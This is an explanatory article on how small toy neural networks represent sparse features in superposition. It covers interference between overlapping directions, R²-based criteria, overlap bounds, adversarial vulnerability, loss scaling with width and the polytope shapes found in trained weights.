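# How small neural network toy models represent features, and how representation quality is measured

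## Toy networks, features and what it means to represent one

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of steps called layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights and adds up the products. The total for a given input is that neuron's activation, and the activations between input and output make up the network's hidden activity. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. The algorithm doesn't assign meanings to the hidden activations, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to work out afterwards what they mean.

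It is hard to work out what the hidden activity in a large network represents. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and nobody has a list of the quantities the network represents, so researchers have nothing certain to check a proposed interpretation against. A toy model is a very small network that researchers train on artificial data made from quantities they choose, so they already have a list to check against. Each of these quantities is called a feature, and it is a single input number that is zero on most inputs.

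A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its total. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 0.8 stays 0.8 and −0.3 becomes 0. Squared error is the difference between an output and its target, multiplied by itself. Networks are usually trained to make the average squared error small.

### The standard model

Most of this research starts from a network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparsity imitates real data, in which most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which sets how much an error in that feature counts.

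The network first squeezes the n features into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input from them:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, h is the hidden activity, W^T is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of biases, and y is the output. A perfect network would give y = x. Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error, added up over features and inputs:

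L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − y_i)²

Column i of W, written W_i, is the feature direction of feature i. When feature i has value 1 and all others are zero, the hidden activity is exactly W_i. When several features are on, the hidden activity is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To estimate feature i, the network takes the inner product W_i·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors), then applies the bias and the ReLU. The network therefore uses the same vector to write the feature in and to read it out. Elhage and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because it makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. Other models use a separate readout direction v_i, which need not equal W_i.

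For a feature that the network does not store, the bias can supply the feature's average, which is the best constant guess. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias removes small spurious signals by pushing them below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, identical except that it has no ReLU at the output.

### The first demonstration

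The first experiment used n = 20 features and m = 5 hidden dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. Regardless of sparsity, the linear network represented the five most important features in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen.

When features were always on, the ReLU network stored only five of them. As the features grew sparser, it began to store more. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, while the most important ones each kept their own dimension. At high sparsity, all the stored features shared dimensions, and negative biases appeared. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

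A smaller case, with five features in a plane, is easier to visualise. When the features are dense, the network stores two of them, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Why does the ReLU matter so much? For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to write the loss, roughly, as

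L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

where |W_i| is the length of the direction. The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length one. The second charges for every overlap between two directions, whatever its sign, and in a linear network the charge always cancels the benefit of storing an extra feature. Now take two features in a single dimension, with W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, and add a ReLU. If feature 1 is on at 0.8, the raw estimate of feature 2 is −0.8, and the ReLU changes it to the correct value, zero. Things go wrong when both features are on at once: values of 0.8 and 0.5 leave a hidden activity of 0.3, from which the network reads 0.3 and 0. The sparser the features, the rarer that coincidence.

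Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic findings, and their comments appear alongside Elhage and colleagues' paper. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves the contrast for a close relative of the model, which replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, drops the bias and lets feature values be negative as well as positive. The paper compares networks by the most they can reduce expected squared error below that of a network that always outputs zero. If each feature is on with probability p = 1 − S, this reduction is of order pm for a linear output, and for any network whose directions do not overlap. With a cubic output, more than m³ features and p below about 1/m³, overlapping directions achieve a reduction of order pm³. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified,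 so it gives the rate at which the advantage grows with m but not its size in any particular small network.

### Interference and superposition

Suppose that a decoder, meaning any rule that estimates feature values from the hidden activity, uses the readout direction v_i for feature i. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), splits the result into two parts:

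v_i·h = (v_i·W_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·W_j) x_j

The first part is the signal, and the second is interference, the contribution of every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to v_i.

Whether overlapping feature directions lose information depends on which inputs occur. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, maps to the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue maps to the same point, because the green and blue contributions cancel two thirds of the red. No decoder can tell the two colours apart from that point alone. But if at most two of the three features are ever on together, every point corresponds to exactly one colour.

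Interference can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that when features tend to occur together, one can help to reconstruct another, as "December" helps with "Christmas". In that case, even a linear network benefits from using overlapping directions. The linear network in the first demonstration placed its features at right angles partly because they were independent.

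To say how well a decoder recovers a feature, Prieto and colleagues use the quantity R², computed for each feature separately:

R²_i = 1 − (average squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i)

The variance measures how much the feature varies around its average. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it does worse. Dividing the squared error by the variance is important for sparse features. For example, if a feature is zero on 99% of inputs and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, a decoder that ignores the hidden activity and always outputs zero has an average squared error of only 0.0033. That looks excellent, but the decoder's R² is slightly below zero.

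Elhage and colleagues used the word superposition loosely for a representation with more features than dimensions. Their formal criterion is that W^T W, the table of inner products between all pairs of feature directions, has no inverse. This is too easy to satisfy when applied to all n features, because W^T W never has an inverse when n exceeds the number of dimensions, m. Even the linear network that dropped fifteen of its twenty features would meet the criterion.

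The definition by Prieto and colleagues is stricter, and it is the one adopted here. Fix a tolerance ε, say 0.1. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their inner product is not zero; and
2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε.

Dropped features fail this test because no information about them reaches the hidden activity. Overlap alone can also make features fail. In a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. He found that when both features are important and not very sparse, the best network can give them nearly the same direction. The hidden activity then holds little more than their sum. If the two directions are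 identical and the features are independent and equally distributed, the best estimate of each feature is half the sum, and no decoder can achieve an R² above one half.

Opposite directions do much better, but only with a non-linear decoder. Shi and colleagues analyse two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, stored as h = x_1 − x_2. A ReLU decoder recovers feature 1 from the positive part of h and feature 2 from the negative part, and is wrong only when both features are 1. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of one half at every p. At a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are therefore in superposition when p = 0.05, but a researcher who tried only linear decoders would conclude that the network had failed to store them. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, and use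 "linear superposition" for cases where a linear decoder is enough.

The definition does not require more features than dimensions. Two features in a plane with directions 60 degrees apart satisfy it, since a linear decoder with suitable readout directions recovers both perfectly. The case with more features than dimensions is the interesting one, however, and some researchers define their terms by counting features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the 2022 network with equal importance for all features, computes an effective number of represented features from the lengths of the directions. Up to m features can avoid overlap. The paper calls a count between m and n partial representation, and a count of n full representation. Both this count and feature dimensionality (the fraction of a hidden dimension that a feature has to itself) can be computed from the weights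 alone. They do not measure R², so they cannot show whether the second part of the definition is satisfied.

### Why a neuron that responds to two features proves little

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons don't necessarily indicate superposition, because rotating the feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough to produce them.

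In a simple network with two features and two hidden neurons, neuron 1 carries feature 1 and neuron 2 carries feature 2, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 now holds 0.71(x_1 − x_2) and neuron 2 holds 0.71(x_1 + x_2), so each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so their inner product is zero, and the inner product of h with the first direction is exactly x_1, with no interference from x_2. Shi and colleagues use this example to stress that the mixing comes from the choice of axes, while the inner products between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

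In the standard toy model, individual hidden neurons have no special meaning. Rotating all the columns of W together doesn't change W^T W, so the outputs and the loss stay the same, and training has no reason to line features up with neurons. It can have a reason in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, because features that share a neuron can then interfere with each other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) therefore calls it surprising, though possible, for the features in such a layer to be simply rotated away from the neurons.

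The same work describes the opposite case, a network of 100 neurons in which each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Each feature uses a single neuron, yet there are more features than dimensions. By the stricter definition, this would count as superposition only if a decoder could separate the two features on each neuron. Because they share a direction, it could do so only from the other features present, for instance if code features tend to occur together in recognisable combinations.

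### What a test can establish

"The network represents this feature" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the hidden activity carries some information about the feature's value. A stronger claim is that some decoder can read the value to a stated accuracy. Two separate claims are that the feature's direction is known and that the network uses the feature to produce its output.

The ambiguity is older than toy models. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces it through philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Its stock example of information in an awkward format is the retina. The signals leaving the eye contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could pick it out. Even information in a convenient format may have no effect on behaviour.

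Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels.

| Level | What the claim says |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder estimates the feature better than a rule that ignores the hidden activity |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type reaches R² of at least 1 − ε |
| L3, identification | A method finds the feature directions from samples of hidden activity, up to order, sign and scale |
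| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the hidden activity with its reconstruction preserves the network's later behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature inside the network changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it |

The last three levels all concern how a feature is used. A feature can meet a higher level without meeting the ones below it. For example, a later layer may use a feature that no available decoder can read to the required accuracy, and a decoder may read feature values well while the directions that represent them remain undetermined.

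A probe can decode features from a network's hidden activity, h, more accurately than the network's own output does. In the two-feature network with opposite directions, a linear output layer cannot achieve an R² above 0.5. A ReLU probe, which is a decoder that a researcher trains on the hidden activity after the network is trained, would score about 0.95 on the same activity at p = 0.05. The probe's score measures how well the features can be decoded from h, even when the network's output makes poor use of that information.

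Interventions come closer to showing whether a network uses a representation. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a change in behaviour after disabling a component shows that the component matters but not what it does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song because it upsets other circuits downstream, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs and which quantities should or should not change under an intervention, then checking whether they behave as expected.

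### Why it helps to know the features

It is hard to define a "feature" in a large trained network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively favored the last. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and knows the true value x_i of each one for every input, which makes it possible to compute R². The weights contain each feature's true direction W_i, so the experimenter can check whether a method finds the right directions from hidden activity alone. Only one layer takes the hidden activity as input, which makes it much easier to study how the network uses that activity.

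This is also why researchers build artificial test beds for tools meant for large models. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split hidden activity into feature directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether the usual scores for these tools track their actual quality, which it notes can be computed only on synthetic models. Its test model has 16,384 feature directions, all known. Prieto and colleagues also use known features but take their data from real text. Each feature records whether one of 10,000 common words occurs in a passage, so the features occur together as the words do in real text.

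The equation h = Wx gives every feature a direction by construction, so experiments with this network cannot test whether large networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the pentagons would.

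## Calculating the errors that overlapping directions cause

When a linear decoder reads feature i along the readout direction v_i, its estimate is the signal, (v_i·W_i) x_i, plus the interference, or cross-talk, Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·W_j) x_j. The estimate is right for every possible input only if v_i·W_i is 1 and v_i·W_j is 0 for every other feature j. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call interference positive when v_i·W_j is above zero, because feature j then inflates the estimate of feature i, and negative when it is below zero. In the standard network v_i equals W_i, so the overlap matrix W^T W contains all of these dot products.

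Random directions show roughly how large these errors can be. Suppose a coin toss sets each entry of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m, so that every direction has length one. The inner product of two directions is then a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m, and this sum has mean zero and variance 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, or 0.1 when m = 100. If five other features are on at value 1, the interference in feature i's readout is the sum of five such overlaps. Their signs are independent, so their variances add up to 5/100. The typical error is √0.05, or about 0.22, so the readout of a feature that is off will often be around 0.2 or −0.2.

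If the five features take random values between 0 and 1 instead, the average squared value is 1/3 and the typical error drops to 0.13. In general, the typical error grows with the square root of k, the number of active features, and shrinks with the square root of m. The total number of features doesn't affect the error, because inactive features contribute nothing.

The total number of features affects the worst-case error. With 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, there are 499,500 pairs, and about forty of them overlap by 0.4 or more. Errors from several overlaps can also add up instead of partly cancelling. If no overlap exceeds μ in size and k other features are on with values of at most 1, the error can be as large as kμ. For example, five overlaps of 0.1 with the same sign can give an error of 0.5, more than twice the typical error. Guaranteeing a small error on every input therefore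 takes more dimensions than keeping the average error small.

### Reading along a different direction

It seems natural to read a feature along the direction that stores it, but this is not always best. Take two features in a plane with directions 60 degrees apart:

W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (1/2, √3/2)

The hidden activity is h = (x_1 + x_2/2, (√3/2) x_2). Reading along W_1 gives x_1 + x_2/2, so half of feature 2 leaks into the estimate of feature 1. The readout direction v_1 = (1, −1/√3) gives

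v_1·h = x_1 + x_2/2 − x_2/2 = x_1

and v_2 = (0, 2/√3) recovers x_2 in the same way. There is no error on any input, although the feature directions overlap by 0.5. The reason is that v_1 is at right angles to W_2, and v_2 to W_1. Garg and colleagues make the general point that each readout direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. The feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

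In an extreme example, they start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_1, …, c_n and two further vectors, a and b, nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Feature i gets the direction W_i = c_i + λa and the readout v_i = c_i + λb. With λ = 3, any two feature directions point almost the same way (a cosine of about 0.9), while each feature's readout is almost perpendicular to its own direction (a cosine of about 0.1). The readouts still work because, for i ≠ j, v_i·W_j is close to c_i·c_j, which is close to zero. Estimating interference only from the overlaps between feature directions would therefore greatly overstate it.

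Such arrangements need long vectors; here every direction and readout has length √10. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the lengths are close to 1 and the errors are close to zero, each readout must point nearly along its own feature and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Long readouts also amplify any noise in the hidden activity, because the noise variance in the estimate is proportional to the readout's squared length. For two unit directions at an angle θ, the exact readout has length 1/sin θ. Compared with reading along the feature's own direction, it multiplies the noise variance by 4/3 at 60 degrees and by about 33 at 10 degrees.

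### The least possible overlap

The 60-degree example has as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and Shi and colleagues review how much. For n directions of length one in m dimensions,

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. To see why, include the terms with i = j for a moment. The sum of all n² squared inner products equals the sum of the squared entries of WW^T, a table with only m rows and m columns. The m diagonal entries of that table add up to n, the sum of the squared lengths, and m numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The full sum is therefore at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. The n terms with i = j are each 1, and subtracting them leaves the bound. Directions reach it exactly when they spread evenly over all the dimensions, an arrangement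 that mathematicians call a unit-norm tight frame.

Dividing by the number of terms, n(n − 1), gives the average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, which yields the Welch bound on the worst pair:

max |W_i·W_j| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For five features in a plane, the squared overlaps add up to at least 7.5, and the largest overlap is at least 0.61 in absolute value (the Welch bound). In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squares add up to 1.5 per feature and 7.5 altogether, so the pentagon has the smallest possible total, but its largest overlap in absolute value is well above the Welch bound. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach both of the corresponding bounds for three features.

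When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is close to 1/m, the value for random directions. With n = 1,000 features and m = 100 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0090, against 0.0100 for random directions. Arranging the directions carefully therefore can't reduce the average much in a large, crowded network.

A bound on overlap gives a bound on error once we specify the inputs and the decoder. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and the decoder reads each feature along its own unit-length direction. The expected squared error on feature i is then the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features, so the total error for n features in m dimensions is at least n(n − m)/m. For the pentagon (n = 5, m = 2), the total error is 7.5, or 1.5 per feature, which is worse than the error of 1 per feature from always guessing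 zero.

A separate readout can reduce the error, but only up to a limit. Perfect recovery would require the table V^T W of all the readout values v_i·W_j to be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table has rank at most m, because everything passes through m dimensions, so its total error is at least n − m. For five features in two dimensions, that minimum is 3. In the pentagon, the best readout directions are the feature directions multiplied by m/n = 0.4. This weakens the signal, which adds an error of 0.36 per feature, but it cuts the interference per feature from 1.5 to 0.24.

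| Five uncorrelated features, two dimensions | Total squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean | 5 | 0 for all five |
| Pentagon, read along the features' own directions | 7.5 | −0.5 for all five |
| Pentagon, best separate linear readout | 3 | 0.4 for all five |
| Store two features at right angles, drop three | 3 | 1 for two, 0 for three |

The last two rows show why linear networks gain nothing from superposition on such data. The lowest total error a linear decoder can reach is n − m for any set of directions that uses all m dimensions, so the pentagon only spreads the same error over more features. Sparsity doesn't help either. It reduces a linear decoder's average error, but it reduces the variance of the features in the same proportion, so R² doesn't change.

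### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

A ReLU at the output changes the calculation, because the size of an error then depends on how many features are on. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by that number. With p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is on,

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n

where L_k is the expected error with exactly k features on, added up over every choice of those k features. As p falls, the terms with few active features come to dominate. For five features with p = 0.05, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and only about 2% have two or more.

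If no feature is active, the hidden activity is zero and the network outputs ReLU(b). The correct output is zero, so L_0 penalizes only positive biases.

Now suppose that only feature i is on, with value x. The output for another feature j is

ReLU((W_j·W_i) x + b_j)

and it should be zero. If the overlap W_j·W_i is negative and the bias is zero or below, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs exactly zero. Negative interference is therefore free when one feature is on. This is why the ReLU network prefers opposite directions to other ways of sharing a dimension, and why overlaps of −0.5, as in the 120-degree arrangement, do no damage on these inputs.

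Positive interference reaches the output, and a negative bias can block it but also weakens the signal. If two unit directions have an overlap of 0.2 and there is no bias, the network outputs 0.2 for feature 2 when only feature 1 is active, with value 1. A bias of −0.2 removes this false output for every value of feature 1 up to 1. But when feature 2 is active at 0.8, the network then outputs 0.6 for it, and it outputs 0 for any value below 0.2.

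For values uniform between 0 and 1, the false readings of feature 2 without a bias contribute an average squared error of 0.0133 when feature 1 is on alone. The bias of −0.2 eliminates that error but adds 0.035 when feature 2 is on alone, so it increases the total error. The best bias is about −0.055, which reduces the sum of the two errors to 0.0080. If feature 2 had many neighbours with positive overlaps, a stronger bias would be worthwhile, because it would remove a false reading for each of them while weakening feature 2's own signal only once. The network can also lengthen the feature directions to make up for part of the lost signal. Elhage and colleagues saw this in trained pentagons, whose points lie off the unit circle.

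Even negative interference causes errors when two features are on. If three features are at 120 degrees to each other, with no bias, each active feature's output falls by half the other active feature's value. When two features are on at value 1, the network therefore outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. If their values are 1 and 0.4, their outputs are 0.8 and 0, so the network misses the weaker feature completely. As in the colour example, which has the same geometry, a more elaborate decoder could still recover both values if at most two features are ever on.

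So the ReLU network makes errors on such arrangements only when features are on together, and as independent features become rarer, this becomes rare faster than the features themselves do. For the two opposite features that Shi and colleagues analyse, each on with probability p, the total squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. But a network that drops a feature can output the feature's mean instead of 0, which reduces the error to p(1 − p). Storing both features then gives the smaller error when p is below one third, rather than one half.

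Even when each feature is sparse, two or more can often be active at once. With 20 features at p = 0.05, about 26% of inputs have two or more active. With 400 features, an average input has 20 active. In many trained toy networks, however, features form small groups at right angles to each other, so only members of a feature's own group interfere with it. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes compounding interference less likely and the single-feature term L_1 more important.

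### Inputs that make the interference add up

In these averages, overlaps with different signs partly cancel and the bias removes small remainders. An adversarial example, which is an input with a small change designed to cause a large error, can overcome both effects. Without superposition, the row of W^T W for feature 1 is (1, 0, 0, …), so only changing feature 1 can change the network's estimate of it. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). An attacker can slightly raise the features with positive overlaps and lower those with negative overlaps, so that all their contributions to the estimate have the same sign.

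The effect can be large. Among input changes of a fixed length, the one that shifts the estimate most is proportional to the row itself, and the shift equals the length of the change times the length of the row. For 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, the row has a length of about 3.3. Such a change with length 0.1 alters feature 1 by only 0.03 and each other feature by about 0.003, but it shifts the estimate of feature 1 by 0.33 before the bias and ReLU are applied.

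Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable their toy networks were to adversarial attacks that changed the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the error. This worked badly on very sparse data, because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and small adjustments didn't change them. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the rows of W^T W and used the one that increased the error most. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

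The calculation above suggests why. For unit-length directions, the squared length of feature i's row equals the number of features per dimension, which is the reciprocal of the feature's dimensionality. If we ignore the bias and ReLU, the squared error from the best attack is proportional to this number.

The attack succeeds because it turns on many features slightly, whereas the network was trained on data that turn on a few features strongly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* makes a related point about theory.

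That paper, from 2025, notes that compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that many claims about superposition rely on, guarantees accurate recovery with high probability for random inputs but not for adversarial ones. It also argues that the errors compound in deeper networks, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

Making a network more robust to adversarial attacks might also reduce superposition. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on attacked inputs, superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are convincing explanations that don't involve it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the question from synthetic toy models to public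 datasets.

### Loss and network width

The random-direction calculation also predicts how fast errors should shrink as a network gets wider. If a network stores many more features than its m dimensions, in directions that spread roughly evenly, the average squared overlap is about 1/m. Squared interference should then also fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed this as an explanation for part of the neural scaling laws, which describe how the loss of language models falls regularly as the models grow. Their toy simulations agreed with the prediction. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues also tested openly available language models and found that the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

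The 1/m prediction depends on the network storing all the features. If it stored only the m most frequent ones, without overlap, the loss would come from the features it dropped. When feature i is on with probability proportional to i^(−α) and α is above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features falls roughly as m^(−(α−1)), so the loss exponent depends on the data. Even with strong superposition, a steep enough frequency distribution changes the geometry, and the loss exponent in Liu and colleagues' toy model then approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. They measured an α near 1 for the frequencies of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and placed language models in the range where the 1/m prediction should hold.

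*Emergent phases of superposition* reports another boundary, which appears even when all features are equally frequent. The experiments used 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, some features had direction vectors of substantial length while the rest had vectors of almost zero length, and the loss fell slowly as width increased. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction and the loss fell approximately as 1/m.

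A comparison of two errors explains the transition. Dropping a feature produces an error that doesn't depend on m, while storing it produces an interference error that shrinks as m grows. In a narrow network the interference error is larger, so the network does better by dropping some features. The two become comparable at a width of order k log(n/k), which is about 265 for these numbers, up to a constant factor. Well above that width, the predicted loss per feature is

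L ≈ (2σ²k²/(mn)) log(n/k)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's value. The k² arises because more active features mean both more outputs that need an accurate value and more interference in each. Well below the critical width, dropped features dominate and the loss grows only in proportion to k. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width and lower the loss.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, include the 1/m width term in a formula for a language model's total loss. The formula also has separate terms for depth and training time, and a constant that scaling does not remove. They fix the exponents in advance and fit only the coefficients. The formula agrees with data from Pythia, a family of open language models, but those models span a limited range of sizes, and Liu and Gore consider this evidence less conclusive for the width and depth terms than for the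 time term. Data from the Chinchilla models, which cover more widths and depths, support the width and depth terms better.

A good fit doesn't establish what causes scaling laws. Researchers more commonly attribute them to power laws in the data, with models learning frequent or important things first. Liu and colleagues examined overlaps directly, but only in the final weight matrix, which converts hidden activity into token scores, and they treated each token as a feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that these measurements don't identify what drives the loss throughout the network. They propose testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when experimenters change the width or the feature statistics.

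## Measuring the weight vectors: lengths, overlaps and shapes

The weights of a toy network contain every feature direction, so a researcher can study its representation without running it on any input. The simplest measurement is the length of W_i, the weight vector for feature i. In the standard network, feature i at value x contributes a signal of |W_i|²x to its own readout. A length near 1 returns roughly the right value, and a length near 0 means the network doesn't store the feature. A length slightly above 1 can offset a negative bias. For example, with a bias of −0.1, a squared length of 1.1 gives the correct output for a feature at value 1.

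A feature with length 1 may still share its dimension with others. To detect sharing, Elhage and colleagues project all the other feature directions onto the direction of W_i and add up the squares:

s_i = Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. The sum is 0 when W_i is at right angles to every other feature direction. When it reaches 1, other features can jointly move the hidden activity along Ŵ_i as far as feature i does. Squaring removes the sign, so s_i is the same for an overlap of −1, which a ReLU can often deal with, and an overlap of +1.

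The squared norm of the weight matrix, ||W||² = Σ_i |W_i|², is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. Stored features contribute about 1 each and the rest about 0, so the total is roughly the number of stored features. The total is still useful when individual lengths are hard to interpret. For example, if 400 equally important features are always on, a network with 30 hidden dimensions does best by keeping 30 perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, but these needn't correspond to 30 particular features. If the directions are spread evenly across the features, each feature has a squared length of only 0.075, but the total is still 30.

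Dividing the number of hidden dimensions by this total gives the average number of dimensions per feature, m/||W||².

### From an average to individual features

Elhage and colleagues tracked this average in networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. Within each network, all features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity changed between networks. As sparsity increased, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 for a while, then fell and stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features in 30 opposite pairs. Changing n made little difference as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of stored features.

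Geometry may explain why opposite pairs are so common. When one feature is on and the biases are zero, only positive overlaps cause errors. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive overlap with one another, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. A network that stores more than 2m features must therefore have some positive overlaps.

An average of 1/2 could also come from a mixture of features with very different amounts of space. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined a dimensionality for each feature:

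D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

The sum now includes feature i itself, whose term is |W_i|². The formula therefore combines the first two measurements:

D_i = |W_i|² / (|W_i|² + s_i)

A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1, and D_i falls as its overlap with other features grows. In a pair of opposite unit-length directions, the other feature contributes (−1)² = 1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each of the other two features has an overlap of −1/2 and contributes 1/4, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, the other four features contribute a total of 1.5, so D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

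| Shape | Features | Dimensions | s_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |

In every row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This holds whenever the weight vectors have equal length and are spread evenly over the space they occupy. If their lengths differ, the feature with the longer vector has the larger D_i. For example, if W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −0.5 in a single dimension, the features have dimensionalities of 0.8 and 0.2.

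Checking the length separately is still useful, because a vector of length 0.01 at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1 even though the network barely stores the feature. This is rare in a crowded network, where a very short vector usually overlaps with longer ones and has a D_i near 0.

### The shapes in trained networks

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in the same experiment, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for features the networks didn't store. These are the values for the shapes in the table. There was no cluster at 1, even though the average number of dimensions per feature was 1 for dense data, probably because training on dense, equally important features doesn't favor aligning a network's 30 dimensions with individual features.

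Some expected fractions, such as 3/5, were missing too. A triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle with one point above it and one below, holds five features in three dimensions, but the plot showed points at 2/3 and 1/2 together instead of a cluster at 3/5. This is because the bipyramid consists of a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it, and features in one group don't interfere with those in the other. The five fractions still add up to three dimensions, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

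Mathematicians call this way of combining shapes in perpendicular spaces a tegum product. It may explain why shapes familiar from three-dimensional geometry appear in a 30-dimensional hidden space, since the network fills that space with many small, separate shapes.

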